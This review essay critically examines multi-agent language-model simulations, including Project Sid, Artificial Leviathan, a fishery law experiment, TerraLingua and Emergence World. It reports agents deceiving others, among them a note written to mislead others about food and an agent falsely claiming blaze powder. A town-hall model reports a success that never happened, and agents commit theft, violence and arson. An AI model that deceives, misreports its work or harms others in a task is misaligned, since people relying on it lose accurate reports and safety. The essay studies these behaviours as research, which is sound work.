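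It is less clear whether the tax was a collective rule. The agents complied, and they adjusted when the law changed. But Altera left out police because it thought enforcement would make the simulation too complex, and Ahn and colleagues don't describe any agent refusing to pay or others reacting to a refusal. It's also unclear what an agent lost by giving up a fifth of its inventory in a 20-minute run. Yang told Mitchell that the language model supplies the common sense that laws are meant to be followed. If so, the constitution worked as an instruction that every agent had read. A better test would be to add a few agents that refuse to pay and see whether the others complain, shun them or stop paying too.

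The voting system was democratic, but all three influencers in a run took the same side, either for taxes or against them, according to both the method description and the appendix. One sample influencer, Thorin, believes that taxes are too high and tries to win other agents over. Another, Lira, wants a rate of at least 25%. Ahn and colleagues list no run with influencers on both sides. They also list none without influencers, which would have shown how the constituents amend the law when nobody campaigns.

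Thorin's persona also states that the tax rate "should be around 5-10%", the same rate as in the amended constitution of the anti-tax run. The rate in the law probably came from the designers' text. Nobody had to be persuaded before it was proposed, because the influencers' opinions went straight to the election manager, whose prompt asked for amendments that reflected all views. The constituents still had to vote for it, so their votes are a real result, but the influencers had helped shape the amendments they voted on.

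The experiment could have produced voting blocs, because constituents had different occupations and starting inventories, and a merchant and a builder might have wanted different taxes. Ahn and colleagues report tax payments but don't break down the votes by occupation, and each run had only one vote, too few to show that the same agents side together over time. The same set-up could test for parties if it had two influencers on each side and a vote every ten minutes.

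### Topics and a religion among 500 agents

In the largest experiment, 198 agents started in six towns and 302 in the countryside between the towns. Ahn and colleagues used a language model to summarise the agents' goals into themes, or "memes", then counted each theme's keywords over time. Agents in the countryside produced fewer memes each than agents in towns. Agents in the town of Woodhaven favoured ecological themes, and those in Clearwater favoured pranks.

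Altera didn't tell any town what to like, but the towns' different interests are weak evidence for local culture. Every agent had a memory that Woodhaven lies in a forest, which may be enough to get language models talking about planting trees. No similar memory explains the pranks in Clearwater, but two or three mischievous agents among the town's 33 randomly generated personalities could have started them. There was only one run, so we can't tell whether Clearwater would always end up with pranks. Yang told Mitchell that rerunning a thousand-agent simulation from the same start gives "pretty different" results.

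The themes also show how peaceful this society was. They include dance parties, talent shows, meditation circles and town halls, but no quarrels. Even pranks appear as a way to strengthen bonds. One of the thirteen themes, "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", is a bug that made agents obsess over one material.

The religion was Pastafarianism, a parody religion whose god is a Flying Spaghetti Monster. Altera made 20 agents its priests and wrote in their personas that they "cannot help but continue to invite others". All 20 started in Meadowbrook, a town of 33 agents including the priests. Ahn and colleagues counted any other agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a direct convert, and any that said only "pasta" or "spaghetti" as an indirect one. Both numbers rose for two hours without levelling off, and the area within earshot of a convert grew as priests and converts travelled.

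The total number of converts could not have fallen, because the definition let agents move up the scale but never down. An agent that asked others to stop talking about the Spaghetti Monster would count as a direct convert for the rest of the run. The experiment measured how far a topic of conversation spread, much as news of Isabella's party spread in Smallville. There was no rival religion, and the researchers did not test whether converts acted as a faction by helping each other more than they helped unbelievers.

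Yang told Mitchell about a run in which some agents couldn't find certain villagers and reported them missing to the mayor, who proposed a search party. The mayor's son had recently converted to the religion and knew that the priest was planning a religious event. He suggested merging the two into a pasta party, at which everyone would plant torches to guide the lost villagers home. He persuaded others, and they planted the torches. Altera noticed only because its chief technology officer wandered into the world and wondered why torches were everywhere.

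Yang called this completely emergent, since Altera had only told the priest to spread his religion and the mayor to run the town. The agents did come up with the plan themselves, and they acted on it. By the definitions used here, the search party plausibly counts as a coalition, because its members acted together on something that would have been hard to do alone. But this is a single anecdote that resembles a children's story, so narrative role-play would explain it just as well.

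### What such agents cannot show

Ahn and colleagues acknowledge the project's main limitation: their agents run on models that learned from existing human knowledge, so they cannot simulate how innovations such as democracy, money or systems of communication emerge from nothing. They add that the agents can work within existing social structures but lack strong innate drives, such as survival, curiosity and community, that would push a society to develop. These limits are hard to reconcile with a launch post from two months earlier, which advertised an emergent government even though Altera had supplied the voting system.

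This limitation concerns where institutions come from and leaves open whether they work. People who copy their club's rules from a book still have rules if they follow them. Likewise, agents that recall democracy from their training data could still use it to form coalitions or bind a minority, and an experiment could detect this from their behavior. The objection therefore defeats claims that *Project Sid* shows how civilizations begin, but researchers could still use similar worlds to study how groups behave once institutions are in place.

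### Minecraft teams since 2024

By August 2025, Altera had renamed itself Fundamental Research Labs and was selling agents for desktop computers and spreadsheets, according to Prosus (2025), an investor in the company. Prosus described *Project Sid* as 1,000 agents completing tasks more effectively together than they could individually, but the published experiments don't include that comparison.

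Later work on Minecraft has focused on teams with a set task. *PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets two teams of two agents against each other in two-minute matches. In one game, the teams harvest mushrooms and can destroy each other's crop. In the other, they compete to cook the most valuable food. Most opponents were fixed programs. After five matches against the same opponent, the researchers' system won 47% of its games against that opponent and 38% against a different one. It learned partly by reading the other team's chat and guessing its tactics.

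This is rivalry, which *Project Sid* lacked, and the agents responded to their rivals' actions. But the designers assigned every agent to a team, and the score is the difference between the two teams' points, so no deal between them could help both. Schipper and colleagues mention an earlier system that is closer to coalition behaviour, in which Minecraft agents with diverging goals negotiate a contract that benefits all of them.

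In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (October 2026), Faldor, Singh and Raileanu gave four agents running on Google's newest model one objective, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The agents acted by writing short programs and communicated through the game's chat and shared notes. They won after 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. For comparison, Altera's lone agents collected an average of 17 kinds of item in half an hour, and Ahn and colleagues listed navigation and building together among their agents' main weaknesses.

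Nobody assigned roles, though the instructions said that the players would decide how to share the work. Ten minutes in, an agent named janesick proposed a division of labour, and within a minute auratian replied with a different plan. The disagreement didn't last, and soon one agent was looking for food and another for diamonds, while janesick made tools and auratian prepared a portal. This supports the result of the jobs experiment with a much simpler setup, in which no prompt summarised everyone's activities every few seconds.

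The team also policed itself a little. One second after burning to death, janesick claimed to be returning with twelve blaze powder, and within three minutes an agent named gyldenia pointed out the contradiction. Altera's tax experiment had no such reactions, which are part of what makes a rule collective. The rule itself came from the researchers, who instructed every agent to report honestly.

As evidence about coalitions, the run has the same gap as *PillagerBench*. The four agents shared a single goal, their instructions named their teammates, and none had a reason to leave or to exclude anyone. It isn't clear that they needed each other. Faldor and colleagues cite a community project in which one Claude Opus 5 agent killed the dragon alone, using 37 ready-made Minecraft tools. They ran their own team only once and didn't test a lone Gemini agent under the same conditions. To study coalitions,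 researchers could put eight agents in the same world, promise a reward that only four can share, and record who teams up with whom and what happens when a partner keeps the diamonds.

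## Artificial Leviathan: choosing a sovereign in a state of nature

No police enforced the tax law in Altera's Minecraft towns. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people can't live safely together without a power that enforces rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes’s Moral and Political Philosophy*, he imagined a "state of nature" without government, in which people are similar enough in strength that nobody is safe from the others. Everyone badly wants to stay alive and has the right to take whatever seems necessary to survive. People compete for scarce goods, and even peaceful people have reason to strike first in case a neighbour attacks. The result is a war of all against all, in which farming makes little sense because someone else may take the harvest. People can escape only by promising to obey a sovereign with absolute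 authority in return for protection. They may do so by agreeing with one another or by submitting to a conqueror who threatens them, and they are no longer obliged to obey if the sovereign stops protecting them.

### Nine agents with food and land

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Leviathan*, put language-model agents into a state of nature to see whether they would end up under a sovereign. The study came out in June 2024 and used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, because the stronger GPT-4 was too slow for long runs. Nine agents each started with some food and land, ate one unit of food a day and chose one action a day:

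- farm, which yields the agent's land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1
- rob another agent of food or land
- offer another agent a trade
- donate food or land, which no agent ever did

The victim of a robbery can resist or concede. If it resists, the chance that agent A beats agent B depends on the difference in their strength:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

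Two equally strong agents each win half the time, and an agent that is one point stronger wins 73% of the time. The winner gains food or land, as well as social standing. A victim that concedes permanently becomes the robber's subordinate. The robber may then take whatever it likes from the subordinate and is supposed to protect it from everyone else in return.

Each agent's prompt gave numerical values for its aggressiveness, covetousness and strength, and listed its possessions and the last 30 events it had taken part in. The agents had no relationships at the start.

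### From robbery to a single ruler

Dai and colleagues ran the basic version four times, and each time all the agents ended up under one ruler. In the run they describe, more than 60% of the early actions were robberies. Agents then began to concede, robbery became rarer and farming more common, and on day 21 the last agent came under the sovereign. The researchers also compared behaviour before and after that point across all 85 of their runs, including those with altered settings:

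| Share of all actions | Before a single ruler | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robbery that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| Accepted trade offers | 4.4% | 6.8% |

Dai and colleagues conclude that the agents reached a commonwealth with peace and flourishing trade. Robbery almost disappeared, but the change in trade was less impressive. Agents made more offers under a ruler but accepted 30% of them, down from 33%.

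It isn't clear that hunger drove the early robberies. "Artificial Leviathan" gives each agent's starting land as one unit in one place and ten in another. An agent eats one unit of food a day. One unit of land produces half a unit of food a day on average, and ten produce five. In a sample memory, an agent that gained nothing on its first two days harvests 2.8 units of food on the third, which would be impossible with one unit of land. If ten is right, an average agent could have lived comfortably by farming.

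### What changed the outcome

The results differed little between runs with 5, 9 and 15 agents, and aggressiveness and covetousness had no clear effect. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but it may also mean that the model ignored the numbers it was given for these traits. The prompt gave the range for covetousness as 1.1 to 1.6, but the program drew the values from a distribution so wide that fewer than one in ten would fall in that range.

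Memory mattered more. Across 83 runs, agents with longer memories came under a single ruler sooner (r = −0.38), though memory length accounts for only about 15% of the variation. Agents that remembered just one day took more than 90 days on average to do so. When the researchers erased an agent's memory each time it became a subordinate or a superior, reaching a single ruler took 36 days instead of 21. Robbers whose victims gave in also robbed again sooner than those whose victims fought back.

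The most revealing setting was top-p, which controls how many of the model's less probable words the program may choose. At 0.5, the program chooses only from the most likely words that together make up half of the probability. Agents at this setting only robbed and resisted, and low values of top-p delayed or prevented the rise of a ruler. Near 1, which was the default, agents sometimes chose actions that didn't exist, such as "party" and "inherit". So submission was usually not the model's most probable answer, and agents needed some randomness to choose it.

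### How much the rules supplied

The idea of yielding to another agent came from the prompt. A robbed agent read in its prompt that conceding would make the robber its superior, and it had to answer with one word, CONCEDE or RESIST. It had no option to call for help, form a defence pact with other victims or give in for just one day.

The rules also made a single ruler very hard to avoid. Nine agents start without a superior. Whenever one of them concedes, it passes under the robber along with all its subordinates, so the number without a superior falls by one. That number can't rise again, because subordinates may not rebel or leave. After eight concessions, one agent rules the rest. Agents that picked their actions at random would eventually reach the same end, as long as they kept robbing and occasionally conceded. Dai and colleagues varied the personalities, memory and population, but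 didn't remove the rule that makes submission permanent.

Chance alone wouldn't make agents with longer memories submit sooner, but the prompt also included instructions on when to submit. According to the prompt, an agent that had never lost to a robber wouldn't want to concede, and resisting stops being "the correct option" only after many losses to the same robber. An agent that remembers only one day can't count its losses. The effect of memory therefore shows that agents could respond to experience by following a strategy the designers wrote.

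The prompt also contained much Hobbesian psychology. It described the agents as self-centred, suspicious of others and free of ethical restraints, and stated that robbery raises an agent's social position while farming doesn't. According to the prompt, "glory is more important than self-preservation" and the agents would rather die than suffer slander. This goes further than Hobbes, who thought that most people strongly want to stay alive and that only a minority take pleasure in power over others. Dai and colleagues accept that their results come from drives and constraints they wrote into the prompts, and claim only a "structurally Hobbesian" pattern. They nevertheless describe the agents as gradually learning to cooperate.

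Even the peace afterwards is hard to credit to the ruler, because an agent's prompt also changes when it concedes. The old prompt told it to distrust people it didn't know. The new one tells it that its superior protects its land, that it must never act against that superior, and that it knows everyone in its group well. To measure the new prompt's effect, the researchers could give all nine agents the subordinate's prompt on day one, before any robberies, and see whether they rob each other.

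*Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), which applies Hobbes to agents trained by reward, divides Hobbes's solution into three parts: agents distrust each other, a majority consents to limit its own rights, and an authority has the power to reward and punish. In *Artificial Leviathan*, the distrust comes from the prompt, and each agent submits individually to whoever is robbing it. This resembles Hobbes's submission to a conqueror more than an agreement among equals. The ruler has no available action for protecting or punishing anyone, so it can't do the job its subjects obey it for. The subjects also don't act together to get anything, so the commonwealth isn't a coalition.

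The model might also be replaying a famous text. GPT-3.5 Turbo must have seen many summaries of *Leviathan* in its training data, and the prompts use Hobbes's vocabulary, including "commonwealth", "glory" and "violent death". Dai and colleagues report no test for this. Barrie and Törnberg raised the same objection to the naming game, but here the prompts come closer to identifying the source.

A good control would describe the same world in neutral words and let subordinates leave at any time. In half of the runs, the ruler would defend its subordinates, and in the other half it would take their food and let others rob them. Agents replaying the story should submit to a strong ruler and stay in both cases. Agents responding to payoffs should desert the ruler that doesn't protect them, as Hobbes's theory allows. Agents that choose at random would show how much the rules achieve without a language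 model.

### Five agents that write laws for a fishery

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents write the rules themselves. Five agents share a lake for up to twelve rounds. The lake starts with 100 tons of fish, its maximum, and the fish left after each round double, up to that limit. The agents can therefore catch 50 tons a round indefinitely. Each agent needs seven tons a round, or 35 for the whole group. An agent that catches too little draws on its savings, and if they don't cover the gap, it starves and leaves the game permanently.

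Each round, the agents go through these steps:

1. They choose how much to catch.
2. They discuss the situation and may propose laws, written as short computer programs.
3. A checker runs each proposal on a copy of the world. It rejects laws that create or destroy fish, overdraw the shared treasury, set a catch limit too low to live on, or remove every agent. The author sees what went wrong and can revise the law twice.
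4. The agents vote. The ballot shows a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of what it would change at once, including the names of any agents it would remove.
5. A law that wins a majority runs automatically every round until the agents repeal it. The checker keeps watching and undoes any change that breaks its rules.

A law can limit an agent's catch. The game confiscates all of the excess by default, but the agents can pass a law that lowers the rate. A law can also move fish between savings and the treasury, or exile an agent by making it inactive. The game enforces laws whether or not the agents respect them, unlike the voted tax in Minecraft, which each agent had to carry out itself. Laws are also more powerful than the elected leaders other researchers have added to the same fishery, who can only steer the discussion.

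Rehm tested eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs each. He counted a group as surviving intact if it lasted all twelve rounds and nobody starved. Exile didn't count against it, so a group that expelled four of its five members could still qualify.

When fish were plentiful, 21 of 40 groups survived intact without laws and 30 of 40 with them, a gain of 22.5 percentage points. The result is promising but not firm, because the p-value rises from 0.035 to 0.211 after correction for Rehm's six comparisons. The gain also depended on the model. With laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no intact groups to four out of five, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one.

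The advantage disappeared when food ran short. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity shrinks to 56 tons, which allows a steady catch of 28 tons, enough to feed four agents. One of 40 groups with laws survived intact, and none without laws did. In a milder version, where the lake could just feed everyone if the agents saved early, two of 40 groups survived with laws and two of 40 without.

Agents proposed exile but almost always voted it down. Across all three versions, laws that would immediately remove a named agent made up 17% of proposals, and only 1.6% of them passed, compared with 35% of catch limits. In five-member groups, three agents could have expelled the other two and then had enough to eat, but such a coalition almost never formed. In the harshest version, agents voted for an exile law only 18% of the time when it would have spared them and 6% of the time when it would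 have removed them. However, 91 of the 118 laws of this kind would have removed at least two agents when the lake could feed four, so some of the opposition may have been sensible.

One of those 91 passed. A Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent wrote a law that removed four of the five members, including itself, and three of those four voted for it. The agent described the law as a fair lottery, but the code chose members by length of membership. The remaining agent lived to the twelfth round, so this was the only intact group in the harshest version.

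Agents that proposed exile laws usually didn't name anyone in the code, but wrote rules such as removing the newest member. In the harshest version, without extended reasoning, proposers voted for their own law 66% of the time when the ballot showed that it would remove others, and 19% of the time when it showed that they would be removed themselves. They were clearly responding to consequences, because a character who nobly accepts the rule it proposed would have behaved differently.

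Rehm then held a law fixed and changed what voters knew. When the law would remove the voter, 4% of votes favoured it if fish were plentiful and 34% did under fatal scarcity, where somebody's departure would help the group. A short note added to the prompt had an even larger effect, and could make the same agent look selfish or self-sacrificing. Under fatal scarcity, a note praising sacrifice for the community raised support for one's own removal to 91%, and a note telling agents to put their own survival first lowered it to 2.5%. The first note also promised that sacrifice would be rewarded, so Rehm treats its effect as an upper limit.

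Rehm also varied when an exile law from one of the runs took effect. The law got 8% of votes when it would expel a named agent at once, and 55% when it would expel someone only in a future crisis. Two thirds of the voters on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most of them understood what they were voting on. In a follow-up experiment with delayed laws, naming the future victim reduced support by 39 percentage points if the victim was the voter, and by about 6 if it was another agent.

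Under fatal scarcity, extended reasoning before decisions raised the number of groups that survived intact from one in 40 to eleven, all of which reduced their membership. When one agent could enact laws without a vote, six groups survived intact, too few to rule out chance. When the treasury started with 100 tons of fish, eleven groups survived intact, and ten of them kept all five members. The agents still had to write and pass laws to share out the fish, but with something to share, they rarely proposed exile.

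## TerraLingua and Emergence World: agents that must survive

Scarcity changed how Rehm's fishing groups voted, but his agents could do little except fish, talk and pass laws. Two projects from 2026 let agents move around a shared world, look for food or money, steal and die. If alliances help agents stay alive, these worlds should be good places to find them. TerraLingua used a language model to count alliances in the logs. Emergence World ran the same ten characters on models from different companies.

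### A grid with food, theft and death

*TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, places 20 agents on a grid of 50 by 50 cells whose edges wrap around. Each agent starts with 50 units of energy and loses one each time step. It gains energy by stepping onto food, which is typically worth 10 units in the paper's sample prompts. It dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps. Runs last up to 3,000 steps, so a population can persist only by reproducing. An agent can spend 50 units to create a child, which inherits a slightly altered copy of the parent's personality.

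At each step, an agent chooses one action. It can move, give energy to a nearby agent, take energy from one, reproduce, or create and handle "artifacts", written notes that stay on the grid for as long as their author specifies, possibly forever. An agent can read a note only while standing on it or carrying it. It can also broadcast a free message, which only agents within its field of view receive. In the standard version, an agent sees only the current and previous steps, plus a short memory that it rewrites at every step, so notes are the main way to reach agents born after its death.

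The menu has no action for founding a group, voting or leading, which makes TerraLingua less scripted than Altera's towns. But the researchers gave each agent personality scores, including one for dominance, and the prompt describes a high score as "assertive, controlling, leads interactions". The default prompt also tells agents that they have no set goal and may cooperate, compete or fight.

The researchers ran eight versions of the world, five times each. In the standard version, food was scarce and clustered. Six others each changed one thing, such as lengthening the agents' memory, removing their personalities or making notes unreadable. The eighth, "Abundance", combined plentiful food with longer memory. Every agent ran on a 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, which is small by current standards.

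### How a language model codes a coalition

Forty runs produce far more text than a few people can read, so the researchers gave the logs to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a role they call the AI Anthropologist. The group analysis has four steps:

1. A program adds up each pair's dealings over the whole run. Seeing each other counts 0.1, a message 0.5, a gift of energy 1, a theft 1, an exchange of notes 5, and being parent and child 10.
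2. A community detection algorithm divides the resulting network into groups, which may overlap.
3. Claude reads the combined logs of each group and attaches tags from a fixed list. Each tag needs an exact quotation and a confidence score from 0 to 10, and Claude must leave out any tag it scores below 3. Behaviours that last several steps need two quotations from different steps.
4. In a second pass, Claude receives the same logs along with the tags. It checks whether each tag fits its definition, whether the dates match and whether the quotation supports it, then passes, corrects or rejects the tag.

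The tags most relevant to factions are:

- "coalition formed", when two or more agents explicitly declare an alliance or agreement
- "coalition broken", when a coalition explicitly dissolves or a member betrays it
- "leader declared", when an agent claims leadership and others accept it
- "leader challenged", when an agent explicitly disputes a leader's position
- "dominance hierarchy", when agents keep deferring to one agent's authority

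The quotations and the second pass should catch tags that Claude made up, but not empty declarations by the agents, because "coalition formed" requires only a declaration. One of the researchers' examples of a coalition begins "Hello being11 and being8! I'm ready to collaborate and explore." This greeting doesn't show that the three agents gained anything by acting together. The auditor uses the same definitions as the coder, so it would probably accept the greeting too. The researchers announce a comparison with human assessments but report no result from it.

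The coding of individual agents probably also undercounts hostility, because Claude can apply a tag only if it can quote a message or note to support it. In one sample from the logs, being2 takes 20 energy from being12 without sending a message. The rule would exclude this theft unless somebody complained. Gifts more often come with an announcement, such as "I gave you 5 energy to support our cooperation." The researchers report that conflict, deception and killing were rare. They attribute this to the cooperative training of language models, but the quotation rule may be part of the reason.

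The groups are not factions. One parent–child link weighs as much as 20 messages, so many groups are probably extended families. Since the program adds up links over a whole run, two members of a group may never have been alive at the same time. A theft also links two agents as strongly as a gift does. The researchers' prompt warns Claude that members of a group are not necessarily friendly.

### Where alliances and hierarchies appeared

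*TerraLingua* shows the rates of coalitions and hierarchies only in a bar chart, with no numbers in the text. It reports that agents formed coalitions through messages and by exchanging notes. Communication and reciprocity appeared at similar rates across all eight versions, while hierarchy varied substantially.

They do give figures for some related tags, and Abundance had the highest for dominance displays (0.37), aggression (0.33), territorial conflict (0.23) and punishment (0.13). If these are rates per community, as the text suggests, Claude found a dominance display in roughly one community in three. The researchers conclude that plenty led agents to defend territory instead of cooperating. But agents in Abundance also had a memory of 20 steps instead of one, and the researchers ran no version with plentiful food and short memory. The longer memory seems to have been harmful on its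 own, since populations lasted 1,671 steps on average in the standard version, 755 with longer memory and 419 in Abundance.

The version with unreadable notes is the most informative because it removed the agents' main tool for organising. Groups in this version divided labour less and kept less shared knowledge than in any other. Agents were less altruistic and stole energy far more often. Yet these populations lasted the longest, for 2,251 steps on average. The researchers suggest that the model coped better with less to read. The cooperation that Claude tagged had no visible benefit for survival. If shared notes and alliances were keeping agents alive, one would expect these populations to die out sooner than the others, although five runs per version are too few to be sure of the ranking.

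The researchers also found that agents read about 41% of the notes from their own community and 6% of those from others, and they described one community whose notes only its members used. This could be loyalty, but geography would have the same effect. Neighbours walk over the same notes, and they are also grouped into one community because they see and talk to one another. A fair test would compare how often agents read insiders' and outsiders' notes that were equally close to them.

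### The Command Beacon and the Freedom Manifesto

The closest thing to a political conflict in TerraLingua is a series of notes late in one run. At step 2,599, a "domination protocol" called for uniting all beings under central leadership and eliminating rival groups. Four steps later, a "command beacon" ordered everyone to report to position (0,6) or face "decisive action", and another order followed at step 2,612. From step 2,664, other notes urged agents to pursue their own goals, and at step 2,707 the "freedom manifesto final" declared mandates outdated. At step 2,790, a new note threatened destruction for unauthorised collaboration.

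Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026) compares this exchange to an early governance conflict. It resembles a factional dispute in one respect, its persistence. No agent lives longer than 100 steps, so the agent that wrote the domination protocol was dead by the time the final threat appeared, and another agent had taken up the cause, or at least its vocabulary.

But the TerraLingua paper presents only the texts. It doesn't trace who wrote each note, whether the writers on each side helped one another, or whether anyone reported to (0,6) or suffered for staying away. There may not even have been one place to report to, because agents in TerraLingua use coordinates relative to their own position, so (0,6) means six cells north of wherever the agent is standing. The two orders named the same hub only if the agents who wrote them were standing on the same cell. An agent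 that reads a threatening order and writes a manifesto against it is continuing a story found in many novels. To find out whether there were two camps, the researchers could check whether agents who had read the manifesto stopped sharing energy with those who enforced the orders.

Other episodes are better evidence of strategy, though not of groups. One agent left a note warning that food was sparse in the south. In its private reasoning, it said it hoped to keep others away and have a clear path. Cognizant mistakenly presents a line from that reasoning, about misleading others, as the content of the note. In another episode, which may be from a different run, being11 repeatedly took energy from being14. Being14 responded by taking energy back and threatening countermeasures, and being11 responded by moving away.

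Cognizant has a commercial interest in such stories. In July, Cognizant (2026) pitched TerraLingua as a place to test business agents before deploying them. In August, Cognizant (2026) described how a satirical scripture it had planted, with six commandments about ranking well with language models, became an "ethical framework" for a population of agents. Altera had similarly supplied its Pastafarian priests. The team released the code and data for the original experiments, so independent researchers can check such claims about them.

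### Five towns with the same ten characters

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), from the company Emergence AI, describes a more elaborate world. Ten agents live for 15 days in a town with more than 40 locations, including a town hall, a library and a police station. They have over 120 tools and internet access, and the town's weather matches New York's. Each agent has a name and a role, such as "resource strategist" or "conflict mediator". An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, which agents can earn by pitching their achievements to their peers, receive as gifts or steal. Town hall proposals can change the constitution or even remove an agent, and they pass if 70% of all agents support them.

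The researchers kept the roles, rules and starting conditions the same in five worlds and changed only the models. Four worlds used one model each, and the fifth mixed all four. Crimes are successful punches, thefts and acts of arson:

| World | Model | Alive at the end | Crimes | Votes and proposals | Articles added to constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | None | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
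| Gemini | Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% of actions, rising throughout | Moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Grok | Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% of actions | Few proposals, high approval | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% of actions | Proposals, but no votes | 0 |
| Mixed | All four | 3 of 10 | 237 | Most votes of any world, close to 55% in favour | 15 |

Akkil and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify all 70,489 actions, which produced much higher totals. It flagged 1,018 violations in the Gemini world, 600 in the mixed world, 414 in the Grok world, 29 in the Claude world and 23 in the GPT-5-mini world. These are not crime counts, because they include failed attempts, suspected lies and agents' later mentions of their own crimes. In the mixed world, the classifier's total is two and a half times the number of recorded crimes, so Akkil and colleagues rely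 on the tool logs instead.

It is no surprise that agents punched and set fires, because the designers gave them tools for both. In the prompt, the designers told agents that they could restore their "influence" by asserting social dominance, listed punching as one way to do so, and added that violence was criminal. They described the arson tool as one for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which comes close to telling agents how to act. More interestingly, models used the same tools very differently. The Claude agents never committed a crime, while the Grok agents began punching and stealing within 90 minutes.

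It is uncertain how far this generalises. The researchers ran each world several times and say the overall pattern was consistent, but they report figures from only one run per world. They chose models for their low cost and speed, and they decline to rank them on these results.

### Stable governance, collapse and shared hallucination

Akkil and colleagues sorted the worlds into five types of outcome, using descriptions they wrote themselves:

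- **Stable deliberative governance** (Claude): agents propose and vote throughout, everyone survives, and there are almost no violations.
- **Collapse** (Grok): fewer than half of the agents are still operating before the 15 days are over.
- **Shared hallucination with sustained conflict** (Gemini): everyone survives and talks a great deal, but crimes keep accumulating, and agents maintain elaborate common stories that the state of the world doesn't bear out.
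- **Dysfunction without governance** (GPT-5-mini): everyone survives and crime is low, but nobody uses the voting system.
- **High-complexity mixed dynamics** (mixed): no other type fits, and subgroups behave in different ways.

Two of these labels don't match the results. All ten GPT-5-mini agents died, so their world can't be one in which everyone survives. They must all have run out of energy, because the only other way to die is to be voted out, and nobody voted. Only three of the ten agents in the mixed world survived, which also meets the researchers' definition of collapse, so three of the five worlds collapsed.

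The "deliberative" label for the Claude world is also generous. Akkil and colleagues treat an approval rate above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping, and this world's was 98%. The voting rule may explain part of that, because the proposer counts as a yes and the proposal passes automatically after six more. The Claude agents cast an average of 5.7 votes per proposal, which suggests that voting usually ended before the last three agents had voted. Flora, the resource strategist, proposed an early law that taxed inactive agents. Its role description already told it to propose taxes and make doing nothing expensive, so the designers had written much of the law in advance, as with the tax rate in Altera's Minecraft towns.

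The voting records also contain the clearest coalition in Emergence World. In the Grok world, Flora and Genome each promised to vote for the other's proposal, and both did, so each gained a vote that it might not have had otherwise. The coalition lasted for that single exchange. Agents in that world made about 25 explicit offers to trade votes, but this was the only trade that the researchers could confirm in the records, so counting offers instead of completed deals would greatly overstate the number of coalitions. In the mixed world, an agent that received credits for its vote returned them in public.

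Calling a story a "shared hallucination" implies that it is false and that several agents believe it. Akkil and colleagues offer little evidence that the beliefs were shared. They checked 16 suspected lies from the Gemini world against the records. Five were real deceptions, three were not deceptions, and eight were claims that the records could neither confirm nor refute, such as an agent's boast that it had rewritten the ledger, which no tool allows. The researchers don't measure how many agents believed or repeated such claims.

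The best-documented shared illusion comes from the mixed world. Its agents proposed creating a new resident, Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for the arrival. They passed a welcome protocol, and the two Claude agents published a letter explaining how Lux would change everything. The population also registered a tool named after Lux and used it three times. The agents were acting together on false information, because the language model that runs the town hall for the platform had apparently reported a success that didn't happen.

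### Flora and Mira

In the mixed world, two agents running on Gemini 3 Flash committed 91% of the crimes. Flora, the resource strategist, was responsible for 77 acts of violence, 9 thefts and 28 fires. Mira, a "behaviour analyst" whose role was to run social experiments on the others, was responsible for 66 acts of violence, 11 thefts and 25 fires. Together that makes 216 of 237. (Elsewhere, Akkil and colleagues attribute 56 fires to Flora, which is more than their breakdown records for the whole town.)

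The published evidence doesn't establish that Flora and Mira were criminal allies. Agents in Emergence World can label each other as, for example, best friend, romantic partner or rival. Akkil and colleagues count the labels in each world but don't state which ones Flora and Mira chose. They also don't describe a pact or a break-up between the two, or say whom the two attacked. In the Grok world, violence spread through retaliation, as when Blackbox punched Anchor and Anchor punched back. If Flora and Mira were enemies who spent much of the run hitting each other, one would also expect their totals to be similar.

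The model alone doesn't explain Flora and Mira's behaviour either. Akkil and colleagues argue that crime rates follow the model rather than the role, but the third Gemini agent, Anchor, committed only three crimes. Its role was to provoke conflict, and its description recommended physical confrontations. Crimes made up 0.6% of Anchor's actions, close to the rates of the GPT-5-mini and Grok agents, compared with 7.8% for Flora and 3.1% for Mira. The difference may have come from a partnership, a feud or an early incident that stayed in the pair's memories.

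In the published figures, crime in the mixed world rose quickly and then levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues interpret as either saturation or growing restraint. A simpler possibility is that one or both of the main culprits, Flora and Mira, died. Together they committed nine tenths of the crimes, so the death of either would flatten the curve even if no agent became more restrained. The two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely, were apparently among the three survivors, so at most one of Flora and Mira can have lived to the end.

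Since the company has released logs of the run, other researchers could settle whether this was an alliance. They could check every punch and theft to see whether Flora and Mira spared each other and attacked the same agents. They could compare the timing of the fires with a null model that shuffles each agent's fires among the hours when it was awake and near a building. Transfers of credits between the two would be stronger evidence, since agents need credits to stay alive. If the pair did fall out, the transfers should stop and attacks between them should begin.

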